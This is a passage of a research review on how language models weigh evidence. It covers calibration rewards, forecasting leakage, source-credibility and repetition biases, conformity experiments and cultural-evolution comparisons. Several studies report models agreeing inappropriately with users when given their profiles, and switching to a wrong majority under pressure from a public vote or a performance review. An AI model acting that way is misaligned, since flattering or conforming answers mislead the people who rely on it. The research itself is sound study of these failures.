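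Several groups have developed similar rewards. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over different levels of risk tolerance. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves that a version of the Brier score works when the model states its confidence as a single token. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

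Damani and colleagues varied the evidence as well as the reward. For each HotpotQA question, they removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and left distracting paragraphs in their place. A model could do well on the confidence part of the reward only if its stated confidence depended on how much of the needed evidence it had. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

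| Reward | Trained and tested on HotpotQA | Trained on HotpotQA, tested on other sets | Trained and tested on mathematics | Trained on mathematics, tested on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Correct answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Correct answers and honest confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The model trained with the combined reward was almost as accurate on HotpotQA (62.1%) as the model rewarded only for correct answers (63.0%). Asking the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the combined reward rather than the request.

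An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. On those questions, the model assigned higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and it sometimes assigned high confidence to two contradictory answers.

### Forecasting events after the training cutoff

No document reports the result of an event that hasn't happened yet, so forecasting is a good test of whether a model can do more than repeat a stated answer. Once the outcome is known, it can also serve as a training reward. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier work by Turtel and colleagues improved Brier scores by 5 to 10% by training on outcomes. It also warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which is probably a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

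The difficulty is keeping the outcome out of what the model reads. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains models that search the web on past questions and rewards them with 1 minus the Brier score. All the outcomes came after the underlying model's release, and the 265 test questions were settled after every training question. A blocklist keeps out prediction markets, a filter removes pages and lines from after the forecast date, and a second language model checks what is left. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), the background summaries were supposed to leave out the market price, but a check of 1,024 summaries found eight that contained it or a figure close to it.

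#### How badly date filters leak

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoided the problem by saving the evidence in advance. They took 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where people bet on events, and dropped any whose market price implied a probability above 90% or below 10%. Starting on 14 September 2026, they searched for information on each question every two days with four search services and stored the results, about 131,000 in total. After the events, they gave the stored results to models released before the collection began, hiding any result that showed the question's own market price.

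They also repeated the searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, with filters that should have excluded later pages. Depending on the service, the filtered results nearly stated the outcome for 43 to 92% of the questions. Filters can miss pages that keep an early date when their content changes, as when a preview of a match becomes a report of the score. Gemini 3.8 Flash achieved a Brier score of 0.080, far better than the market, when it read the set of results that revealed the most outcomes. It scored 0.224 on the same questions when it read results that the researchers had saved before the outcome. Good scores on past questions are therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill unless the researchers can show what the model could read.

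#### How models compare with people

On the 144 questions that had been settled and could be scored, the last forecasts before each event gave these Brier scores:

| Forecaster | Without search results | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
| Market price | – | 0.176 |

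Always answering 50% would score 0.25. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.208 with search results and 0.266 without them. Although it came out after the events, its score without search results was worse than always answering 50%, so there was no sign that it had learned the outcomes in training. All the models trailed the market by more than chance would explain. The comparison is demanding because traders can use information that the searches missed. The results also come from one batch of questions covering two weeks, which may not be typical.

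Models have had mixed results when compared directly with human forecasters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which the combined forecasts of 12 models rivalled those of a human crowd on 31 questions. It also cites 2025 work in which expert forecasters beat leading models on ForecastBench, an ongoing test that uses questions whose answers are not yet known. Both involved older models, so neither shows how the best models of late 2026 compare with expert forecasters.

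Li and colleagues tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without letting them search. On questions about events from 30 June 2025 onwards, which the researchers treated as unseen, four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better). A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216, so the models gained only 0.024 to 0.033 by reading the question. Three of the four have listed training cutoffs after 30 June, so they may have seen some of the outcomes in training. That probably didn't improve the scores much, because the best score belonged to Claude Opus 4.1, whose listed cutoff is March 2025, and none of the four did better on older questions, whose outcomes they could also have seen.

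### Sound inference or good base rates

A forecaster can score well by knowing how often a type of event happens, without learning anything about the particular case. Suppose 30 of 100 events occur. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster says 60% for 40 of the events, of which 24 occur, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 occur. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better Brier score of 0.15. The second forecaster has better resolution, which is the ability to give different probabilities to events that turn out differently.

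In *ForecastGym*, the average of the four main models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution. Without search results, no model beat a constant forecast of 50%, so general knowledge wasn't enough on these questions. The Claude models that Li and colleagues tested did somewhat better without searching, probably because the researchers' sample wasn't limited to uncertain questions and included many long shots that common sense could rule out.

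All the models in *ForecastGym* improved when they received evidence, though the improvement was statistically clear for only two of the four main ones. Their forecasts therefore depended on the evidence and, on average, moved in the right direction, which is part of what the counterfactual test requires. But a model can also improve by copying a published forecast, and *ForecastGym* hid the market's prices but not every preview or analyst's projection. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market was 99% sure of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000.

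Other errors were clearly failures of inference. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a certain week. Every model had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so the answer would be yes only if exactly 226 passed. Yet three models put the chance at 43 to 60%, while the market put it at 6%. In another case, Claude Sonnet 5 treated undated pages about a 2018 win as news of an upcoming match.

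Such misreadings seem to matter less than gaps in the evidence. On the forecasts where models trailed the market most, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the difference to public information the model never saw as to misreadings. A language model that knew the outcomes identified these causes, and it is easy to find a fact that would have helped in hindsight. Still, the choice of search service changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models.

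Unpublished experiments allow a similar test on questions that news events don't settle. A researcher describes an experiment to a model, records which group it predicts will score higher, and compares the prediction with the result. The result must not have appeared in a preprint, conference talk or press release before the model's training cutoff, and the description must not reveal it. Base rates are a particular problem because scientists tend to test effects they expect to find. If 70% of experiments come out as their designers expected, a model that always guesses the designers' hypothesis is right 70% of the time. To be convincing, a model would have to beat that figure and correctly predict some results that surprised the researchers.

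A forecast based on base rates can still depend on evidence, as when a model trained on a thousand sound studies predicts that the next one will resemble them. The problem arises when the model has learned how often people make a claim instead of how often the claim has proved true. The trial of knuckle cracking that deWeber described would show which of these a model relies on. A model that follows the common claim would forecast more arthritis among the people assigned to crack their knuckles, while one that follows the X-ray studies would forecast little or no difference.

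## How models weigh authority, popularity and repetition in what they read

After training, a model still encounters new claims in the web pages it retrieves and in the answers of other AI agents. Suppose a search on knuckle cracking returns a health charity's page saying the habit is harmless and three blog posts saying it causes arthritis. The model can judge these claims by who published each page, how many people read the publisher, or how many pages agree. Each of these can be evidence, but to pass the counterfactual test, the model should let each one change its answer only as much as its value as evidence justifies.

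### How models rank sources they have never seen

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models contradictions that no training text could settle. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth or a building's capacity. The sources, also invented, were government agencies with names like "Civil Registry of [fictional place]", newspapers with names like "[Fictional place] Herald", social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals with ordinary American names.

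The model read both tables and chose between their two answers, A and B. The researchers measured how far naming the sources changed the choice:

shift = P(A | both sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

A positive shift means that A's source increased the model's preference for A's answer more than B's source increased its preference for B's answer. Many models favour a table because of its position, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

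All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one labelled "No source available". They generally ranked government above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's academic title, age and sex each made only a slight difference.

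Models do not always favor the source they call more credible. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the models' choices in 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139 combinations, the models showed a stronger preference in the same direction when asked directly, but in 38 a significant preference was reversed. Most models also seldom chose "Can't be answered", although nothing in the tables showed which source was right.

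### Prestige or reliability

Preferring the civil registry may be perfectly sensible. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that registries are right 90% of the time and anonymous accounts 60%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds in favour of the registry are

(0.9 / 0.1) / (0.6 / 0.4) = 6 to 1

so a reader with nothing else to go on should move from 50% to 86%. A model could learn this from text in which official records usually turn out to be right. It would behave in the same way if it had only learned that people defer to governments, which would be prestige bias. The invented sources had no history of being right or wrong, so this experiment cannot tell the two apart.

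A test could distinguish using standing as a clue to reliability from prestige bias by setting a source's standing against its track record. The model might first read 20 settled disputes between a national newspaper and an obscure account, in which the account was right 18 times, and then see the two disagree about something new. A model that uses standing as a clue to reliability should switch to the account, while one with a prestige bias would stay with the newspaper. Psychologists give children similar choices between informants. The earlier experiment with random tags showed that models can learn from a source's record during training, but because the tags had no prestige, it didn't test whether a record can outweigh standing.

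In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of prestige. They told six models that they were voting on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room, and gave each model a preference for one fruit. The prompt included a record of earlier meetings in which other participants kept agreeing with one speaker, whose proposals then won. When that speaker recommended the other fruit, four of the six models followed the recommendation more often than when it came from someone not in the record.

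The record showed deference to the influential speaker but no evidence of good judgement, which fits the definition of prestige bias. But the influential speaker was also more familiar than the comparison speaker, which could explain part of the difference. Another version avoided this problem by using a new speaker each time, who wore a shirt in either the influential speaker's colour or another colour. Three models followed the speaker in the matching shirt more often, one followed that speaker less often, and two never followed either speaker. This is weak evidence that influence carries over to new speakers who share an irrelevant attribute. The choice between fruits had no right answer, so the study doesn't show whether deference would override evidence on a factual question.

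### Copies count for more than witnesses

Schuster and colleagues next put a government source against social media users and varied how often the users' information appeared.

| How the social media information appeared | Average change in preference from the version with one table and one user |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One table, with two users named as its sources | 6.2 points |
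| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |

As with copied articles in training data, a second source adds evidence only if it is independent. With the figures used above, a second independent user would cut the odds in favour of the registry from 6:1 to 4:1, and it would take six users in total to overturn the registry. The models did almost the reverse. Two names above one table made little difference, but a second copy from the same user made all 13 models favour the information they had previously ranked lower.

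Most models also preferred a table that appeared twice without a source to one that appeared once with a source. An assistant that searches the web could therefore trust three blog posts copied from a single original over the charity's page on knuckle cracking. People similarly rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

#### Training a model to ignore copies

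Instructions helped only partly. The researchers told models to assess the credibility of the sources and to disregard simple repetition, but in most cases this did not restore the original ranking. They then fine-tuned the small model Gemma-3-4B to answer as if the copy were not there. Training pushed down

loss = 0.2 · D(original without copy, new without copy) + 0.8 · D(original without copy, new with copy)

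where D measures how far the new model's answer probabilities are from the original's. The first term keeps the model's usual source preferences, and the larger second term penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice. The researchers trained it on newspapers and private people, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, with an added instruction to consider credibility.

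When an unattributed table competed with a government one, the effect of repeating the unattributed table fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table when nothing was repeated. When a social media user competed with the government, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

These are large reductions, and they carried over to kinds of source not used in the training. But Schuster and colleagues tested the remedy on one small model and on exact copies, which a developer could delete. They do not know whether the training would help with more realistic documents. The method also trains the model to keep the original model's ranking of sources, whether or not that ranking is justified.

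### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

*The SMeL Test* examines whether models act on what they know about sources. Its questions concern invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. GPT-4o wrote the documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and each document came with a web address. The prompts included a warning to discard untrustworthy documents. In one task, only an untrustworthy document contained an answer, and the model was supposed to say it did not know. In another, a reliable document contradicted an unreliable one. In the last, the model had to write a factual summary without using the unreliable document.

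The table gives failure rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction. In the last two columns, the reliable document was in the style of Britannica.

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Fan fiction contradicts Britannica | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica over the fan fiction when the two disagreed, so it could evidently tell them apart, but it almost always accepted the fan fiction when nothing contradicted it. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning before one summary that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that only the story mentioned. Models that reason before answering did much better on contradictions, while larger models in the Gemma and Llama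 families did not clearly do better than smaller ones.

Some of the answers scored as failures are defensible. The benchmark also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable outlet, with a contradictory detail added to each, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 24% of these pairs, but that includes the 22% on which it answered "I don't know". It is reasonable to be unsure about a shirt colour when two otherwise similar articles report it differently. The tested models were released in 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones.

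Documents can also override a model's correct answers. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model had correctly named the Brazilian who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but gave another name after a group of peers agreed on it. Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence of a learned belief.

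Xu and colleagues propose a better predictor, which multiplies the model's accuracy on the question by its average accuracy on related facts:

score = p₀ · (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_m)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is how often the model answers the original question correctly, and p₁ to p_m are the same figures for m neighbouring facts, such as other events in the same mathematician's career. Knowing connected facts gives a model some protection. When shown a single misleading item about peers' views, Qwen3 still lost 17.6 points of accuracy on the third or so of questions with the highest scores, but it lost 28.8 points on those with the lowest. Three other models showed a similar difference.

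### Agreeing to be right and agreeing to fit in

A model shown other agents' answers may go along with them, as a person in a meeting might. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for going along with a group. Informational conformity is agreeing because the others may know better. Normative conformity is agreeing to gain acceptance or avoid conflict. Only informational conformity can help a learner track evidence, but a model that switches to the majority answer looks the same in both cases.

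Bito and colleagues separated the two kinds of conformity with the fruit vote, which had no correct answer. They kept the other participants' opinions the same and changed one sentence of the prompt. Four of the six models followed the others more often when the vote was public than when it was secret. Five did so more often when the vote would count in a performance review than when it would not. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to a public vote but responded strongly to the review. Five models also followed the others more often when the others had seen the room's wall colour and lighting, which is informational conformity.

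The public vote gave the model no new information about fruit, so something other than evidence changed its choice. Text about performance reviews usually describes people who go along with their colleagues, and a model that predicts text well would continue it that way, so the experiment does not show that the model wants approval. The researchers ran each prompt 120 times, but mostly at temperatures of 0 or 0.1, where repeats largely reproduce one another and provide little evidence of how other votes would turn out.

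Bito and colleagues examined the activations of one model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and found that the public-vote sentence and the sentence about inspecting the room changed them in different directions, especially in the early layers. They suggest that the two kinds of conformity have different internal mechanisms. But one sentence is about ballots and the other about walls and lighting, so activations in the early layers would differ even if the mechanism were the same.

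#### Pressure from a user and from a group

Sycophancy and conformity may have a common cause. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, tested 15 models and found that those that gave in more often to a single authoritative user also gave in more often to three agreeing agents. They explain both with two quantities, calculated from the raw scores L that a model assigns to answers before turning them into probabilities:

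S = L(false | pressure) − L(false | neutral)

I = L(true | neutral) − L(false | neutral)

Zhang and Chen report that models comply when S, the amount by which pressure raises the false answer's score, exceeds I, the true answer's initial lead. Cancelling the term common to S and I turns S > I into L(false | pressure) > L(true | neutral), where L is an answer's score. If the pressure doesn't change the true answer's score, the result follows from the definitions, because this is just the condition for the false answer to score higher. The formula is still useful for describing why a firmly held answer takes more pressure to dislodge. Zhang and Chen also found that confidence lowered the risk of compliance without removing it.

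### Whose majority it is

If a model treated other agents only as sources of information, an arbitrary label on them should make no difference. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani tested this in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) with 12 openly available models on nine tasks, from judging the length of lines to logical deduction. Before answering, the model saw the answers of seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. Conformity was the share of trials in which the model switched to that option from the answer it had chosen alone.

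Without group labels, the average was 13.3%. The researchers then told the model which group it belonged to and labelled the others as members of the same group or a different one.

| How the researchers divided the participants | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
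| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The division into colours produced the largest difference, even though belonging to Group Blue is no evidence of how well someone compares lines. The model was right more often when it discounted the other group's wrong answers, but it had no good reason to discount them. The same habit would presumably lead it to reject a correct majority from the other group.

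The exception was human majorities, where the drop from 13.3% to 11.8% was within chance. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to defer to people, or that models already assume unlabelled participants are human. People react to group membership more strongly than these models do. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity to an obviously wrong answer rose from 32% to 58% when the answer came from the participant's own group, and fell to 8% when it came from another group.

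#### When one participant gives the right answer

A single dissenter greatly reduces conformity in people. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, one ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues added such an ally and varied which group the ally belonged to. The figures below are averages across the three ways of dividing participants into groups.

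| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

When the majority came from the model's own group, adding an outsider who gave the right answer made the model more likely to choose the wrong one. This is an especially clear failure of the counterfactual test, because the only new evidence supported the right answer. The outsider may have drawn attention to the boundary between the groups and led the model to treat the right answer as the other group's.

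Asking the models to reason step by step halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, to 6.7%, and shrank most of the group effects so much that they were no longer statistically clear. However, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), cited by Soffer and colleagues, found that reasoning can also make models resist a majority that is right.

The researchers also described the participants as "safety-aligned" or not, instead of assigning them to groups. Conformity rose to 19.6% when the wrong majority was described as safety-aligned and fell to 6.2% when it was described as not safety-aligned. The label may suggest honesty, but it is little evidence of skill in logic or science, so this result looks more like prestige bias than the preference for civil registries does. However, Soffer and colleagues gave the participants no track record that could have contradicted the label.

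### Following behaviour that carries no information

Models can also misread what other people's choices show. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which shows a liking for Tenits. In another, they preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that they wanted more money.

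The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. They took the fixed sum more often when it was in the currency that people had chosen, and the effect was about as strong in the uninformative version. The researchers read GPT-4o's replies and found that it always interpreted the choice of 12 over 11 as a preference for the currency. A taste for Tenits would be harmless, but GPT-4o drew the factual conclusion that people prefer Tenits, which the evidence did not support.

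The models copied less when copying lowered the expected payoff. In the version with a real human preference, 37.5% of runs followed that preference when doing so did not reduce the expected payoff, and 17.0% did when it halved the expected payoff.

#### Adopting a bias from a description of it

Yechiam and Tarabeih also studied loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. It is usually measured by λ, where λ = 2 means that a loss of $5 weighs as much as a gain of $10. They described an invented experiment in which people either avoided or accepted risky coin tosses, and then offered the models the same tosses.

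When GPT-4o read about loss-averse people, its choices implied an average λ of 1.26 if the experiment had 10,583 participants and 1.22 if it had 43. When it read about people who sought risky gains, the average was 1.07 for both sample sizes. Qwen's figures also barely changed with sample size. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copied without statistical reasoning. That is mostly fair, but even 43 people provide some evidence, because chance is unlikely to explain 75% of them rejecting an even bet, as in the description. The models were wrong to treat the two samples as almost equally informative.

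In the last study, the models read the abstract of a scientific review before they chose. Each review estimated how loss-averse people are.

| What the model read | λ reported for people | λ in GPT-4o's choices | λ in Qwen's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Re-analysis by Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.09 when it was given nothing to read. The paper that described the largest human bias produced the largest bias in the model, even though it presented loss aversion as a departure from sound choice. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

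The models that followed the report may simply have been doing as they were told, because they were instructed to answer using only the information provided, and the only information was a report on how people choose. The coin-toss experiment had no such instruction, so it is better evidence that models copy behaviour by default. Neither experiment shows that reading such papers during training biases a model, because both experiments put the text in the prompt.

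### What a model knows about its user

Many assistants now keep a profile of the user or refer to earlier conversations. This information describes the user but usually isn't evidence of whether the user's claim is true. To measure its effect, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree inappropriately with a particular invented user. They gave each message to 14 models, with and without that user's profile.

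Placing the profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation with an invented user also raised it, even when a different user sent the message. A long analytical text lowered it slightly, so the longer prompt cannot explain the rise. Personal context seems to encourage agreement in general, beyond any effect of knowing the user's opinions.

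The messages were identical in both conditions, which is good evidence that the profile caused the increase. A language model did the grading, but its verdicts matched those of most human labellers on 92% of 299 test cases. The size of the effect in ordinary use is less certain, because the researchers wrote the messages to invite agreement, which most users do not do.

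## Where the comparison with human cultural learning holds and where it fails

Researchers in cultural evolution study how ideas and skills change as people pass them on, and they have worked out in some detail when copying leads to good answers. Their results help show which parts of a model's training work like human learning and which only look like it.

### How people choose whom to copy

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson laid the foundations in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). In their account, a learner can judge a practice on its merits, for example by trying two kinds of fish hook, or she can rely on success bias or conformist bias. They describe conformity with a simple formula. If a share p of the population holds a belief, the share in the next generation is

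p_next = p + D · p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where D, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the conformist bias. A D of 1 matches the case in which each learner asks three people at random and adopts the view of at least two of them. If 60% believe that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, 64.8% of the next generation will. A language model that samples at a temperature of 0.5 turns the same 60% into 69%, so it is more conformist than people who poll three neighbours. The resemblance is close, although a developer can change a temperature setting in seconds and nobody can do that to a village.

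Copying a person has a different weakness, in that it spreads useless habits along with useful ones. A young pianist who imitates a celebrated one can't tell which habits matter, so she may copy the diet as well as the fingering. The Price equation describes this kind of spread for traits that a reward does not target.

In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that learners give skilled people attention and respect in return for the chance to watch them closely. Everyone else can see this deference, so a newcomer who doesn't know who the best hunter is can start with the one the others defer to. They distinguished prestige, which people give freely, from dominance, which someone takes by threat. Prestige is a useful guide only while deference goes to people with real skill, so it becomes unreliable if people defer to someone mainly because others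 already do.

Experiments give the theory some support. Chudek and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, showed 3- and 4-year-olds two adults. Bystanders watched one for ten seconds and ignored the other. The odds that the children would learn from the watched adult were more than twice the odds that they would learn from the ignored one. In a second study, when bystanders watched an adult use tools, children became more likely to copy her tool use but not her taste in food. Brand and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, let 269 people copy one another during a general-knowledge quiz. Participants relied on prestige when it was a clue to success and they had no direct information about who was succeeding.

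In *Prestige-biased social learning*, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) reviewed nearly two decades of research on whether people prefer to learn from those with prestige, and found mixed support. Respected people are often also skilled, older and better known, so outside the laboratory it is hard to tell which of these traits their imitators responded to. It is similarly hard to tell what models responded to when they preferred civil registries to anonymous accounts. For people, the most plausible reading is that they rely on someone's prestige when that person's results are hard to see.

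### Keeping a practice without knowing why it works

Henrich's best-known example of copying, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), is how people process manioc, a root crop also called cassava. Bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash them to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. People can make the roots safe to eat by copying these steps, without knowing about cyanide.

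A single cook would struggle to discover the whole process of detoxifying manioc by trial and error. Boiling the roots removes most of the bitterness and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who did only that would see no harm. Chronic poisoning takes years to appear, and by then she would have little reason to blame a step she had skipped. Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa in the 17th century without the Amazonian methods, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of the continent. Henrich argues that in such cases people do better to copy faithfully than to leave out whatever seems pointless.

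The copying has to be very faithful. If the process has six steps and each new cook loses any given step 2% of the time, only 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 30% of families would still follow all six after ten generations. Communities can repair these losses if cooks compare methods with their neighbours, or if families who keep every step stay healthier and attract imitators.

A cook who insists on the two-day wait would fail the counterfactual test, because she would wait even if her roots had no poison in them. The practice still depends on the facts about manioc, since steps that kept people healthy lasted longer over many generations. A model that recites the same steps is in much the same position, which counts against the argument that a model can't be reliable if it doesn't know why its claims are true. But the practice became reliable because people ate the roots, and a model's version of the recipe is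 tested this way only if someone cooks with it.

### The view that models are cultural technologies

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue in *Imitation versus Innovation* that a language model is best understood as a cultural technology, like writing, print or a library, which gives people access to what others have said. They contrast the faithful transmission of ideas, which can succeed whether or not the ideas are true, with truth-seeking, in which a learner works out the structure of the world from data and revises her picture when new evidence arrives. Culture needs both, and as in Rogers's model, imitation is of little use unless someone else is still investigating.

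They also propose using models to test which skills can be learned through transmission alone. If a model trained only on text masters a skill, the skill can be learned this way, but if the model fails, the skill may require contact with the world. Transmission alone seems to be enough for learning English grammar, since models write it almost perfectly.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) extended the idea by comparing models with markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and loses most of the detail. A model similarly condenses a huge body of text, but can then rearrange it in ways a library can't. Farrell and colleagues write that models have "no conception of truth and falsity", which they think is why invented claims are so persistent. They accept that an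 artificial system could in principle investigate the world for itself, since human brains do, but consider existing systems very far from doing so. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) restates the view and calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

The account describes pretraining well but is less convincing as a limit on what a trained model can do. The chess models that outplayed every player they had learned from did more than give access to existing games, even if they only removed errors. Verifiable rewards also add feedback that a library lacks, because a test can reject a program that every programmer would have written. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that even training that rewards only prediction can produce states that track the truth. It is harder to say whether a system that began by imitating people can discover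 something that nobody wrote down.

### Choosing a new use for an old object

In their first test, Yiu and colleagues gave 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults a goal without the usual tool, such as holding a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. Participants could choose something associated with the sleeve (a coffee lid), something unrelated that would work (a plant pot), or something irrelevant (a succulent). Children chose the object that would work 85.2% of the time and adults 95.7%. When asked which object goes best with the sleeve, children scored 88.4%, adults 84.9%, and the AI models nearly as well. The models did much worse at choosing the object that would work.

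*Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) reports that in the published version of the study, GPT-4 scored 75.9% on the tool problems and GPT-3.5 scored 58.9%. Yiu and her co-authors took these scores as a sign that learning from text may not be enough for tool innovation. Gjerde and colleagues reply that GPT-4 trailed the children by 9.3 points, less than the 10.5 points by which the children trailed the adults, and that nobody concludes from the children's scores that children struggle to innovate.

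They then wrote 20 new problems so that models could not have seen the answers. Each problem included two tempting but unsuitable objects instead of one. In one problem, the best substitute for a broom was a wig. They tested models both with a direct question and with instructions to assess every object before choosing.

| | Direct question | Assessing each object first |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.2% | – |
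| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 86.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 52.3% |

With the longer prompt, GPT-4o's score did not differ significantly from the adults' score. GPT-3.5's replies dismissed the wig as a hair accessory, while GPT-4o's compared its strands to the bristles of a broom. Adding five wrong options lowered all scores, to 79.1% for people and 71.0% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sharp rise in scores between model generations matters more than the remaining gap with people.

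One problem fits the original claim better. In the first of the two experiments, 80% of people chose a ruler to cut a cucumber into cubes, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did very poorly, usually choosing a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that without handling such things, it may be difficult to learn that a ruler is thin and hard enough to cut soft food.

Selecting an object is also easier than explaining how to make it work. *CreativityBench* (2026) found that models up to GPT-5.2 often chose plausible tools but overlooked physical conditions the task required. Greater model size has so far helped rather little with this. The benchmark's measure of correct answers rose from 0.12 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.17 for GPT-5 Mini, then only about 7% more for GPT-5.2.

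### Finding out how a new machine works

The causal test uses a blicket detector, a machine that lights up when certain blocks are placed on it. The rule may be OR, where any one of these blocks is enough, or AND, where all of them are needed together. Yiu and colleagues report that even four-year-olds who could play freely with the machine worked out which blocks mattered. Language models given a description of the children's trials had difficulty inferring the rule. Some cited the researchers' earlier papers as the source of their answers, which shows how hard it is to keep a published test out of the training text.

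AND rules take more work to discover. Suppose that there are four objects, that exactly two of them matter, and that the learner knows this. There are six possible pairs and two rules, so 12 possibilities. The information from a test, in bits, is

information = log₂(possibilities before / possibilities after)

If object A alone turns the machine on, the rule must be OR and A must be one of the pair, so three possibilities remain and the learner gains 2 bits of information. If the machine stays off, nine possibilities remain and the learner gains only 0.4 bits. Under an AND rule, no single object turns the machine on, so a learner who tries objects one at a time makes slow progress. Earlier studies found that adults lean towards OR rules, and *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes 2025 work in which language-model agents showed the same bias, a bias that young children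 did not show.

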